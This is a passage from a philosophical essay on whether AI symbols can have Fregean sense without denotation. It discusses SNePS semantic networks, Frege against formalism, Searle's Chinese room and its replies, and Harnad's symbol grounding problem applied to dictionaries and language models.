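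That reply saves procedural semantics but creates a problem for anyone who wants sense without denotation. A procedure for "red" that includes looking at things relies on contact with the world to settle what "red" applies to. If the procedure includes only operations on symbols, Fodor's principle applies and the procedure does not settle what "red" denotes. According to Dennett, Fodor had come to think by 1987 that a concept denotes a property because of a causal link between them, whatever part the concept plays in a person's thinking.

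### A network in which every node is a concept

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, treats "procedural semantics" as cognitive scientists' name for what philosophers call conceptual role semantics, the view that meaning comes from the part a word or internal state plays in thinking. A semantic network shows some of that role directly. It is a data structure of nodes connected by labelled arrows called arcs. The nodes represent such things as individuals, properties and propositions, and a program can follow the arcs to answer questions or add new nodes.

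The network that bears most directly on Frege is SNePS, the Semantic Network Processing System, which Stuart Shapiro and his colleagues developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo. In *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, Maida and Shapiro (1982) argue that its nodes should represent only "intensions", by which they mean what Frege meant by senses, because the network models the beliefs of a thinking being, and two beliefs about the same object can differ. Nodes and concepts correspond one to one.

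The program therefore stores "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" as two nodes. When it receives the sentence "The Morning Star is the Evening Star", it keeps both and adds a third node for the proposition that they have the same denotation. This proposition does not specify what the denotation is. If the program merged the two nodes instead, it could not distinguish "John did not know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star" from "John did not know that the Morning Star is the Morning Star".

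Maida and Shapiro test the design on a puzzle from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Pat knows Mike's telephone number, Ed dials Mike's number, and Mike's number is the same as Mary's. It follows that Ed dials Mary's number, but not that Pat knows it, since Pat may have no idea that the two share a phone. The network has one node for Mike's number and another for Mary's, so initially nothing stored about one carries over to the other. A rule then permits the transfer for verbs like "dial":

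If x and y have the same denotation and z dials x, then z dials y.

There is no such general rule for "know". But if a third person, Tony, knows that the numbers are the same, and the program learns that he knows one of them, it may conclude that he knows the other.

In SNePS, a node always represents a sense, and the program can treat two nodes as interchangeable only when specifically allowed to. This gives the same result as Frege's theory in these cases, but words don't have to switch denotation after "believes that", a switch the University of Washington notes call artificial.

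The number of nodes depends on what the program learned first. Because Walter Scott published *Waverley* anonymously, King George IV could wonder whether Scott was its author. A network that models the king's beliefs needs one node for Scott and another for the author of *Waverley*. But if the first thing a program learns about *Ivanhoe* is that Scott wrote it, it needs no separate node for the author of *Ivanhoe*. It can add one later if it turns out that somebody doubted Scott's authorship. In this respect, the design is arguably more realistic than a theory that gives every description in the language a sense in advance.

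### Cassie, Santa Claus and black holes

In *SNePS Considered as a Fully Intensional Propositional Semantic Network*, Shapiro and Rapaport use the system to build a model of a mind, which they name Cassie. Someone types in that young Lucy petted a yellow dog and that dogs are animals. Asked who petted an animal, the program answers that young Lucy petted a yellow dog. It infers this from the two sentences and a rule about classes that the researchers had entered beforehand. After the program is told that the dog is Rover and that people love pets, it is asked who loves a pet. It lists Lucy and John, since it can infer from other sentences that both are people and that Rover is a pet.

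In between, the user types that John believes that Lucy is rich, and then asks who is rich. The program answers "I don't know". It has created a separate node for the Lucy in John's belief, without treating her as the Lucy who petted the dog, and it has not stored anyone as actually rich. This is awkwardly cautious, but it keeps what someone believes separate from what is true. The conversation is good evidence that the program can retrieve sentences, draw conclusions and handle simple belief reports, but weaker evidence that the nodes have senses, because the researchers chose the rules and supplied the English words for the nodes.

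Such a network can also represent things that do not exist. It can have a node for Santa Claus, a golden mountain or even a round square, and attach properties to it in the usual way. Maida and Shapiro mention a two-headed unicorn, about which one can sensibly ask how many horns it has. To record that Mike has no phone, the program can link "Mike's phone number" to a node for nonexistence, or store the proposition that nothing is Mike's phone number. William Rapaport bases this treatment on the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that every act of thinking has an object, although the object need not exist.

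Shapiro and Rapaport's 1986 list also includes black holes, as an example of things not yet proved to exist. Astronomers have since found many, and a program with a node for black holes could have kept that node after the discovery. This fits Frege's view of "Odysseus" better than Sainsbury's view that an empty name could not have had the same content if it had denoted something.

However, Maida and Shapiro's account of what gives a node its meaning fits Frege's senses less neatly. Their network has no basic concepts that the others build on. They follow the computer scientist Ross Quillian, for whom the full concept of a word is everything that a search starting from its node can reach. On this account, adding an assertion changes the meaning of every node connected to it. For example, they say that when the network adds the assertion that Mike's number is the same as Mary's, that assertion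 becomes part of the meaning of the node for Mike's number. So when the program learns that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, both senses change. For Frege, the astronomers who discovered this already grasped both senses, and the discovery changed neither of them.

A worse problem arises because every arc in the network has an inverse, so a search can follow it in either direction. Unless a rule stops the search, it reaches the same connected nodes wherever it starts, and the concepts of Lucy and Rover differ only in their positions in the network. Position may be enough to distinguish them, but it is much less than a way in which an object presents itself to someone.

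### Can links between nodes be enough?

Rapaport thinks that relations among symbols can be enough for understanding, a position he calls syntactic semantics. He uses "syntax" for all the relations that symbols have to one another and "semantics" for their relations to what they stand for. John Searle, whose argument the next section discusses, denies that processing symbols can yield meaning.

In *Meinongian Semantics and Artificial Intelligence*, Rapaport (2013) argues for leaving external objects out of the model because whatever a mind thinks about is an object of its thought. Even when someone sees a dog, their further thinking uses an internal representation of the dog. A model of the mind therefore needs a node for the dog as seen, another for the word "dog" and a connection between them, all inside the network. He also observes that logicians usually give the semantics of a notation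 by describing the world in a second notation and showing that the two match. A match between two notations appears to be a relation among symbols.

The observation about logicians is correct, but it isn't enough to support his argument. The second notation helps because its readers already understand it. If they didn't, they would learn from the match only that two sets of marks have the same structure. Shapiro and Rapaport come close to conceding this when they separate two kinds of meaning in the network. Nodes have meaning within the system through their links to other nodes, and meaning for users through special arcs connecting them to English words, which Shapiro and Rapaport describe as the user's interpretation. Without the English words, "Rover is a dog and dogs are animals" has the same form as "Seven is a prime and primes are numbers".

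*The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* offers a related defence, against Fodor and Ernest Lepore, of explaining a word's meaning by structures that mention other structures. It cites the practical success of systems built this way. But it also says that meaning depends on how whole structures relate to one another "and to the world as a whole", which is a weaker claim than that their relations to one another are enough.

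To link the network to the world, Maida and Shapiro imagine a robot with a camera, in which the sight of a given object consistently triggers a certain node or set of features. Connections run from these perceptual nodes to the conceptual ones, and from some conceptual nodes to the motors that move the robot's arms. The robot could then recognise objects, although it might sometimes be fooled. They write that sensors and effectors "finally provide referents" for a node, but they regard those objects as mere examples of the concept and hold that the significance of the node is still its sense. Rapaport suggests that the link could instead come from connections to other nodes, or from consistent behaviour in response to input that improves over time. If the input and output are things like seeing and grasping, this is the same proposal as the robot. If they are only sentences, it is unclear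 what would link the word "dog" to dogs.

### What a node represents

In *A Viewpoint Distinction in the Representation of Propositional Attitudes*, the computer scientist John Barnden points out that the claim that nodes represent only senses confuses two meanings of "represent". An ambassador represents a country by standing in for it, whereas a name represents a person by denoting them. A node inside a robot might stand in for the robot's concept of John and also denote John. Maida and Shapiro reject the idea that nodes denote ordinary objects, so they must mean that the node denotes the concept. But they also describe nodes as parts of the robot that it uses to deal with the world, which fits the idea that nodes stand in for concepts.

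Barnden shows that the confusion causes practical problems. The network stores "Bill believes that John is taller than Mary" using one node that denotes the concept of Bill and another that denotes the proposition that John is taller than Mary. Concepts don't believe anything, so a program interpreting the sentence must go from the concept of Bill to the man. But it must stop at the proposition, because that is what Bill believes, and going on to its denotation would give a truth value.

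A rule that the program never takes the further step for whatever follows "believes" would fail when Bill believes Mike's favourite proposition. The node denotes the concept of Mike's favourite proposition, but Bill believes the proposition that fits this concept, so the program must take the further step. Restricting the rule to nodes that spell out a proposition in full fails for "Kevin's favourite proposition is that John is taller than Mary", where a single node would have to denote both the proposition and a concept of it. Barnden says that Maida and Shapiro replaced Bill with a concept of Bill but forgot to replace the proposition with a concept of the proposition.

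He thinks the problems are probably not fatal and that a more careful network could avoid them. But his distinction matters more for the question of sense without denotation than for the design of SNePS. If a node stands in for a concept of Venus, it may also denote Venus, just as an astronomer's concept does. Calling the node intensional doesn't mean it has a sense but no denotation. Whether it denotes anything depends on something else, such as a camera or the history of the word attached to it.

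In SNePS, the node for Santa Claus is of the same kind as the node for Venus, and the program would run in exactly the same way if there were no Venus, no dogs and no people. In a network without sensors, every node could therefore lack a denotation, and the nodes would still differ in their connections. This goes further than Moschovakis's theory, which needs relations to compute with. But such global emptiness is a case of sense without denotation only if those connections amount to senses. Shapiro and Rapaport describe the nodes as concepts of Lucy, Rover and a yellow dog, and their own English words, which do denote things, make that description intelligible.

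## Searle's Chinese room and Frege's objection to arithmetic as a game with signs

A network whose nodes connect only to other nodes resembles an arithmetic that some mathematicians of Frege's time proposed, in which signs would have rules but no denotations. Frege attacked this view, which philosophers call formalism, in the second volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903), parts of which appear in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960). One of his targets, Eduard Heine, called certain "tangible signs" numbers, so that nobody could doubt that numbers exist. Another, Johannes Thomae, compared arithmetic to chess and wrote that arithmetical signs are empty, with no content except their behaviour under the rules of the game. He considered this an advantage because it "rids us of all metaphysical difficulties".

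### Why a chess position expresses no thought

Frege answers that rules about a piece don't give the piece a content. Unlike the name "Sirius", which designates a star, the black king designates nothing, and the rules of chess only tell players how they may move it. He adds that one rule often covers several pieces and that several rules may cover one piece, so a piece is not related to a rule as a sign is to its sense. This second point is weaker, because a defender of conceptual role could say that the bishop's content is the whole set of rules for bishops, which no other piece shares.

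Frege has a better reason, which concerns truth. If equations express thoughts, the rules of arithmetic must lead from truths only to truths, so nobody is free to stipulate them. Chess has no such requirement, because a chess position is neither true nor false. The inventors of a game can choose whatever rules they like. They could let pawns move backwards, and if arithmetic were only a game, they could let players replace "3 + 4 = 7" with "3 + 4 = 8".

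Frege also asks why people can apply equations but not chess positions, and answers that only equations express thoughts. The same ratio can hold between two lengths, two masses or two intervals of time, so a general truth about ratios is useful in many sciences. Thomae conceded that arithmetic, unlike chess, contributes to our knowledge of nature, but he placed this contribution outside arithmetic proper. Frege objects that a physicist who borrowed a formula from Thomae's arithmetic would assume, without justification, that it expressed a thought somebody had proved. In his view, applicability alone "elevates arithmetic from a game to the rank of a science".

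In the same discussion, Frege imagines someone who doesn't know what the signs of his logical system mean. He gives this person the system's formulas and the rules for transforming them, and asks him to derive one of its theorems. Frege thinks the person might succeed, and might even take the same steps Frege took, though he would find it much harder than someone who understood the signs. A reader who knew the notation could then apply the theorem, because Frege chose his rules with the sense of the signs in mind. So if people can apply a formula, that is good evidence that it expresses a thought, but not that whoever produced it grasped that thought.

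### The man in the room

The American philosopher John Searle made a similar figure famous in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer that he did not. Schank's programs could give such answers because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

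Searle imagines doing the computer's work himself:

1. People lock Searle, who knows no Chinese, in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which characters to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
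5. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

Suppose the programmers become so good at writing rules, and Searle so good at following them, that nobody outside the room can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers are as good in Chinese as in English, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

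Searle later turned this into a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* takes from a work of 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

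The third premise is the controversial one, and the room is Searle's support for it.

### Denotation, sense or grasp

The Chinese characters in the room have senses and denotations, but the man inside doesn't grasp the senses. The people outside can read the characters as questions about a hamburger, and the Chinese word for hamburger denotes hamburgers whether or not the man knows it. If somebody told him in English what the word meant, he would begin to understand it, although its sense and denotation would be the same as before.

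Searle's conclusion about computers goes further. He says that a computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4. He insists that the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, not just that it lacks some information about them, and that whatever meaning they seem to have comes from programmers and users. This amounts to denying that the machine's states have any sense or denotation of their own. The room doesn't directly show that, since the man can report only that he doesn't know what the characters mean. Dennett made a similar complaint, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce semantics with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of semantics.

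The robot reply helps to separate these possibilities. Its defenders imagine putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can do something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. The computer's symbols would then have causal links to hamburgers and nails. Searle answers by imagining himself in the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes to shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states, meaning that none of its states is about anything.

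So Searle does not grant that the robot's symbols denote hamburgers. But many philosophers at the time were adopting externalist views, on which the right causal links give a symbol its denotation. If those views are correct, the robot's symbols could denote hamburgers and the robot would still, according to Searle, understand nothing. If they are wrong, causal contact with hamburgers isn't enough even for denotation. Either way, his objection can't be merely that the symbols lack a connection to things.

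The robot's symbols might also have senses. Its camera could deliver one character whenever Venus appears in the evening and another whenever Venus appears in the morning, and the rules could treat the two differently until the robot receives a sentence that says they denote the same thing. An externalist could say that both characters denote Venus, and a conceptual role theorist could add that they differ in sense. The man handling them would still not know that they concerned a planet, so his ignorance is compatible with the symbols having both a denotation and a sense. The thought experiment is strongest as evidence about grasp, and Searle needs a further argument to show that the symbols have no content.

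A camera would not be enough for understanding on either Searle's view or Frege's account of grasping thoughts. Searle's reason, unlike Frege's, is biological, since he thinks brains cause understanding much as other organs cause lactation.

Fodor accepted that running a program is not sufficient for having beliefs, but he rejected Searle's answer to the robot reply. He argued that a link between the symbols and the world may be the wrong kind if it passes through a man shuffling cards inside the robot's head, but it doesn't follow that every link is the wrong kind. This seems right, although Fodor conceded that nobody knew what the right kind was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would probably soon realise what many of the symbols meant. That is plausible, but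 he would be learning as any foreigner does, by using what he already knows about food and people, so his understanding wouldn't come from the program.

### Who is supposed to understand?

The most common objection is that Searle is asking the wrong party. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and defenders of the systems reply say that the whole system understands. We can state the disagreement more exactly. Let R(s, C) mean that a system s runs program C, and let U(s) mean that s understands Chinese. Taking s to range over possible systems, strong AI claims that

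∃C ∀s (R(s, C) → U(s))

To refute this, Searle has to show that for every program there could be a system that runs it without understanding:

∀C ∃s (R(s, C) ∧ ¬U(s))

Searle offers himself as s. His critics reply that he is only a component of s, as a processor is a component of a computer.

Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules and the characters, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is then inside him, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that the system can't understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him". He also finds it absurd that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with "bits of paper", understand it. Opponents who answered his 1982 review in The New York Review of Books thought this phrase showed that he had misunderstood the systems reply.

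The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that no part of him understands it. Jack Copeland, a philosopher of computing, points out that something in our brains solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us can't solve them. Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the man who has memorised the program to a case of multiple personality. Cole also considers what would happen if someone outside asked, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would depend on the program and its database, not on Searle, and might describe a life quite unlike his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than the man.

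But this conclusion is conditional, and none of these critics has shown that anyone in the room does understand. Searle complains that the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question at issue. He adds that an observer could also describe his stomach as processing information, and nobody credits it with understanding. This comparison is not very persuasive, because the stomach doesn't answer questions. But he is right that the systems reply proposes a candidate for understanding without giving any evidence, apart from the answers, that the candidate does understand.

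### Water pipes and simulated neurons

Other critics replace the rules about restaurants with a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. They argue that if the speaker understands the story, the simulation must too.

Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse, and the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. After he has worked the right valves, Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The program reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

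Searle's rainstorm analogy assumes that understanding is like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce. If understanding is more like calculation, a simulation of it may be the real thing, because a computer that simulates an adding machine does produce sums. Searle would reject this example because he thinks adding machines calculate only in a derivative sense, but then his argument depends on that view, and the rainstorm analogy can't settle the matter.

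The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a harder problem. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with circuits that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking as before. On Searle's view, it seems that at some stage she might stop meaning anything by her words, although neither she nor anyone else would say so. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that our intuitions are any guide to such cases. In their example, someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, even though light is an electromagnetic wave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the case of the pipes, Searle relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand, rather than on what he would know in the room. There is less reason to trust that intuition than his report that he can't read Chinese.

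### The rule book is in English

The British philosopher Margaret Boden pointed out that the man in the room does understand a language, because he has to read the rules. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04* reproduces the central passage of her "English reply". She writes that the man could forget roughly 99 per cent of his vocabulary, including "restaurant" and "chlorophyll". But he might need "find", "compare", "two", "triangular" and "window", and he must understand conditional sentences to follow a rule that tells him to hand out a squiggle when he sees a squoggle. This fragment of English corresponds to the programming language that a computer would use for the same job. For Boden, understanding a word partly means that the word sets off the right mental procedures, and a running program does something comparable. Chrisley, in *Weak Strong AI*, develops her reply into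 the claim that a computer can achieve some understanding solely by running a program, even if it can't achieve all of it that way.

Searle's 1980 paper contains a possible answer. People speak metaphorically when they say that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, and Searle holds that a programmed computer understands exactly as much as a car or an adding machine, which is nothing. On this view, the understanding of English in the room comes from the man and would disappear if a computer took his place. A computer makes a comparison when an instruction changes some voltages, and nothing inside it reads the word "compare" and works out what to do.

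Boden's reply is nonetheless the closest of these objections to the idea of sense without denotation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says elsewhere that a program's consequences give it "a toehold in semantics", one that is "not denotational, but causal". So an instruction's meaning might consist in what it makes the machine do. But this would explain only the meaning of words for the machine's own operations. "Compare" makes the machine compare two patterns, whereas "hamburger" doesn't make it do anything that has more to do with hamburgers than with planets. It is also doubtful that making something happen is a way of presenting anything, since a key turns a lock without having a sense.

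### What the premises establish

If the three premises are true, no system understands solely because it runs a certain program. This conclusion is narrower than the one people often draw from the Chinese room. Searle says that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think too. He even allows that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can describe as running a program, because we fit that description ourselves. Someone who believes that a language model understands can therefore accept his conclusion and attribute the understanding to something besides the program, such as causal links to the world or a history of learning. The premises also allow output to be meaningful, since they concern only what a program can contribute to a mind.

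But people who think, as Rapaport does, that symbols get content from their relations to one another will not grant the third premise, because it contradicts their theory. Crane thinks the premise is true but still says that Searle begs the question by assuming it. The thought experiment could independently support the premise only if the man's ignorance showed that the whole system lacks content, and defenders of the systems reply deny that it shows this.

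The first premise is also open to question. A program on a shelf may be purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical device in which one state causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle would answer that a recipe specifies its ingredients, whereas the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of stones. If the program can run on any of these, running it can't produce anything that depends on a particular material. This is a fair reply to the parody, but it doesn't refute his opponents' view that the pattern of causes common to all these machines is sufficient for content.

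Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that some programs do have content. They followed Carnap in treating understanding as the use of "intensions", his counterpart of Frege's senses, and claimed that anyone who inspected certain programs could find intensions at work in them. But these programs learned intensions by associating words with their denotations, which the programs detected through sensory input. If Simon and Eisenstadt are right, a computer can have Fregean senses, but their evidence concerns senses acquired together with denotations.

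### The room after language models

As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse like a native speaker was science fiction. That objection is out of date, because language models now converse fluently in Chinese without hand-written scripts about situations such as eating in a restaurant. Searle intended his argument to cover every program, including those that learn, so he would also apply it to a man in the room carrying out a language model's computations.

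If the man carried out a language model's computation by hand, though, most of his rules would concern arithmetic on vectors rather than the shapes of characters. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions to process one token, which would take him more than 440 years at one operation per second. Dennett thinks that speed matters because a system that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly replies that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. But the calculation makes it less clear what the man's ignorance proves, because nobody would expect a person who spends centuries multiplying numbers to notice what the whole computation is about.

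Some of Searle's earlier critics agreed with him about Schank's programs but not about neural networks. The Churchlands said that the brain transforms vectors and thought that the room used the wrong kind of computation. Language models also transform vectors, so this objection is more relevant now than it was in 1990. Searle could answer that a rule for multiplying numbers is as formal as a rule for matching shapes. That is true, but the dispute would then depend on his third premise.

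Opinions about language models vary widely. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they produce as people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without knowing why the equations are as they are. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2024 that language models had learned to understand human language. Schank had changed his mind by 2015 and held that no computer could understand what people told it. Hossenfelder's comparison is helpful, but a physicist who uses an equation without knowing why it holds usually knows what its letters stand for, and Searle's man lacks that knowledge of his symbols.

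The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports answers that ChatGPT gave in 2024. ChatGPT explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger" and said that it understood English words. But when asked about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The encyclopedia suggests that later systems may stop contradicting themselves in this way, and that "real" understanding would then be undetectable and irrelevant to what people use language for.

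Neither of ChatGPT's answers is much evidence of whether it understands. In Searle's room, anyone can ask the man in English whether he understands Chinese, and he will answer without using the Chinese rule book. A language model has no such separate way to answer, because it produces either answer by the same process whose understanding is in question.

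## A dictionary whose words are defined only by other words

Searle's man had instructions he could read but no explanation of the Chinese characters. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner whose only source of information is a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which explains every word in other Chinese words. She looks up a word, finds a string of words she doesn't know, looks those up and finds more.

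Harnad considers the task difficult but not hopeless if Chinese is to be her second language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already had and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He considers it impossible if Chinese is to be her first language, and he thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how such symbols could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad raised this problem only for symbolic programs, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks, and that Harnad was hopeful about solving it.

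### The regress and the child among white boxes

Suppose a learner can understand a definition only if she already understands every word in it. Let t(w) be the time at which she learns the word w. If v appears in the definition of w, then t(v) < t(w). Choose any word, then a word from its definition, then a word from that word's definition, and so on. Because the dictionary is finite, the chain eventually returns to an earlier word w. Then t(w) < t(w), which is impossible. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) reaches the same result and adds that people could get the missing meanings through the senses or from something innate.

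Ordinary sentences seem to raise the same difficulty. A child who hears that dogs have fur learns something about dogs only if she knows what fur is. In a thought experiment from 2026, a child hears plenty of sentences but sees only featureless white boxes. Her parents call one box "dog" and another "tree" as they point to them, and they also chat as parents do about shops, bread and dogs chasing balls. The thought experiment is meant to show that she would never learn what these words mean, and that an AI system trained on text is no better off.

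She probably would fail to learn "dog". But the case doesn't cleanly test learning from sentences, because the pointing misleads her. It gives her good reason to think that "dog" names a certain box, and then she hears that it has fur. A text-only model gets no such false evidence. In other ways she is better off than the model. She can count boxes, get hungry and hear when a voice is loud, so "two", "hungry" and "loud" could mean to her roughly what they mean to anyone. She doesn't grasp "dog", but the word still has its usual sense and denotation when her parents use it, just as the characters in Searle's room still have theirs.

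Some philosophers, known as holists, reject the assumption that words must get their senses one at a time. They can compare a language to a pair of simultaneous equations:

x + y = 10
x − y = 4

Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y. Someone who insisted on finding each value before the other would never start. But adding the equations gives 2x = 14, so x is 7 and y is 3. The senses of "dog", "fur" and "tail" might likewise become fixed together once a learner has heard enough sentences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a related view held by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who use conceptual role semantics to argue that a model can learn important parts of meaning from text.

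This is a good answer to the claim that learning could never begin, but it leaves open whether learning would succeed. Some sets of equations have many solutions, and x + y = 10 alone has infinitely many. The solver also already understands 10, 4 and the plus sign, whereas in a dictionary with no grounded words, every symbol is an unknown.

### A dictionary of four words

A very small dictionary makes both the problem and Harnad's solution easier to see:

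- **big:** not small
- **small:** not big
- **house:** a big hut
- **hut:** a small house

The words "not" and "a" are taken as given here, as Harnad does with function words, because they have rules of use but nothing to point to. A learner who knows none of the four words cannot use any of the definitions. But if she has learned "big" and "house" from examples, she can work out that "small" means not big, and she then knows both words in the definition of "hut".

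The dictionary contains two loops, one joining "big" to "small" and the other joining "house" to "hut", so she has to ground one word from each. Either word in a loop will do, so there are four smallest sets of words she could ground. Grounding "big" and "small" instead would leave her unable to learn "house" or "hut".

The same dictionary shows that the holist's equations can have more than one solution. If we swap "big" with "small" and "house" with "hut" throughout, we get the same four definitions. So if the sense of a word were just its position in this pattern, "big" and "small" would have the same sense, although they are opposites. Real dictionaries are much less symmetrical, and language models learn from far more than definitions, so a holist can still hope that a whole language has only one solution.

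### How many words a real dictionary needs

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) looked for the smallest grounding sets of four English dictionaries. A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order. The researchers treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps to define. A set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every loop in this network. If every word in a loop is unknown, the reader can't learn any of them without first learning another. If there is no such loop, the reader can always find an unknown word whose definition uses only known words.

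The researchers kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, and ignored function words and word order. They then removed every word that no definition used. This left other words unused, so they repeated the step until they could remove no more. They call what remains the Kernel. They then searched the Kernel for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every loop of definitions, which they call a MinSet.

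| Dictionary | Words, first meanings only | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The MinSets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible, because finding the smallest is extremely hard. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant their definitions to use a controlled vocabulary of 2,000 words. The study found that they had not kept to it, although fewer than 500 words would have been enough in principle.

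Like the four-word example, each real dictionary has more than one MinSet, and the number is huge. Most of the Kernel is a Core of words defined only by one another, as "big" and "small" are. The rest consists of small groups called Satellites, whose definitions also use words outside the group, as those of "house" and "hut" do. Every MinSet includes words from both the Core and the Satellites. On average, people learn Core words earlier and use them more often than other words, while Satellite words are more concrete, though these differences are not very large.

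The percentages depend on drastic simplifications. Keeping only each word's first meaning discarded between a third and two thirds of the entries, so a word like "bank" would lose one of its senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also don't think that anybody learns a language by grounding one MinSet and then reading definitions. The study can't refute the holist, because it starts from the assumption that a loop of unknown words stays unknown. But if some words do need grounding, the results suggest that very few do, and that a learner with the right few hundred words could in principle learn the rest from text.

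### What grounding supplies

Harnad's original proposal has two stages. A learner first forms internal copies of what her senses receive, which let her tell one horse from another. Trial and error then teaches her which features separate horses from mules, giraffes and stones, and she acquires a detector for horses. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this part. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, a definition can do the rest:

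"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one. "Unicorn" can be defined in the same way, as "horse" & "horn", even though nothing fits the definition. So the theory accounts for individual words that refer to nothing, but not for a language in which no word refers to anything.

A horse detector links the word "horse" to the animals it is true of. It may also be part of the word's sense, since recognising horses by certain features is one way they can be present to a thinker. But not every competent speaker shares that part, because a person born blind can understand "horse" without being able to recognise one by sight. Xie and Alanwar also recall Hilary Putnam's observation that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly, because the community includes people who can. So a speaker's word can denote elms even if that speaker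 has no elm detector.

A detector is not enough for understanding either. Harnad says that a system that reliably responds "horse" to horses is only labelling them until it can combine that label with others into statements. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, similarly warn that a system may pass a test of reference to objects but fail tests of inference or social use.

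*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, applies the theory to language models. People ground some words directly, by perceiving and handling things, and others indirectly, through definitions made of words they have already grounded. Since indirect grounding has to start from direct grounding, Harnad concludes that a text-only model has neither. On this view, the model is a "super-dictionary" that can extend any definition as far as a reader likes. Like an ordinary dictionary, it can ground a new word for a person who understands the words in the explanation, but the word remains ungrounded for the model. Harnad bets that the model's MinSets would be about as small as an ordinary dictionary's.

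In Harnad's terminology, words like "cat" have referents and only whole statements have meanings, so there is no separate place for the sense of a word. He thinks models mainly lack the link to denotation. Searle objected that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", in the wording of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). Harnad answers that Searle could carry out any program by hand, but could not become a robot's sensors by following rules.

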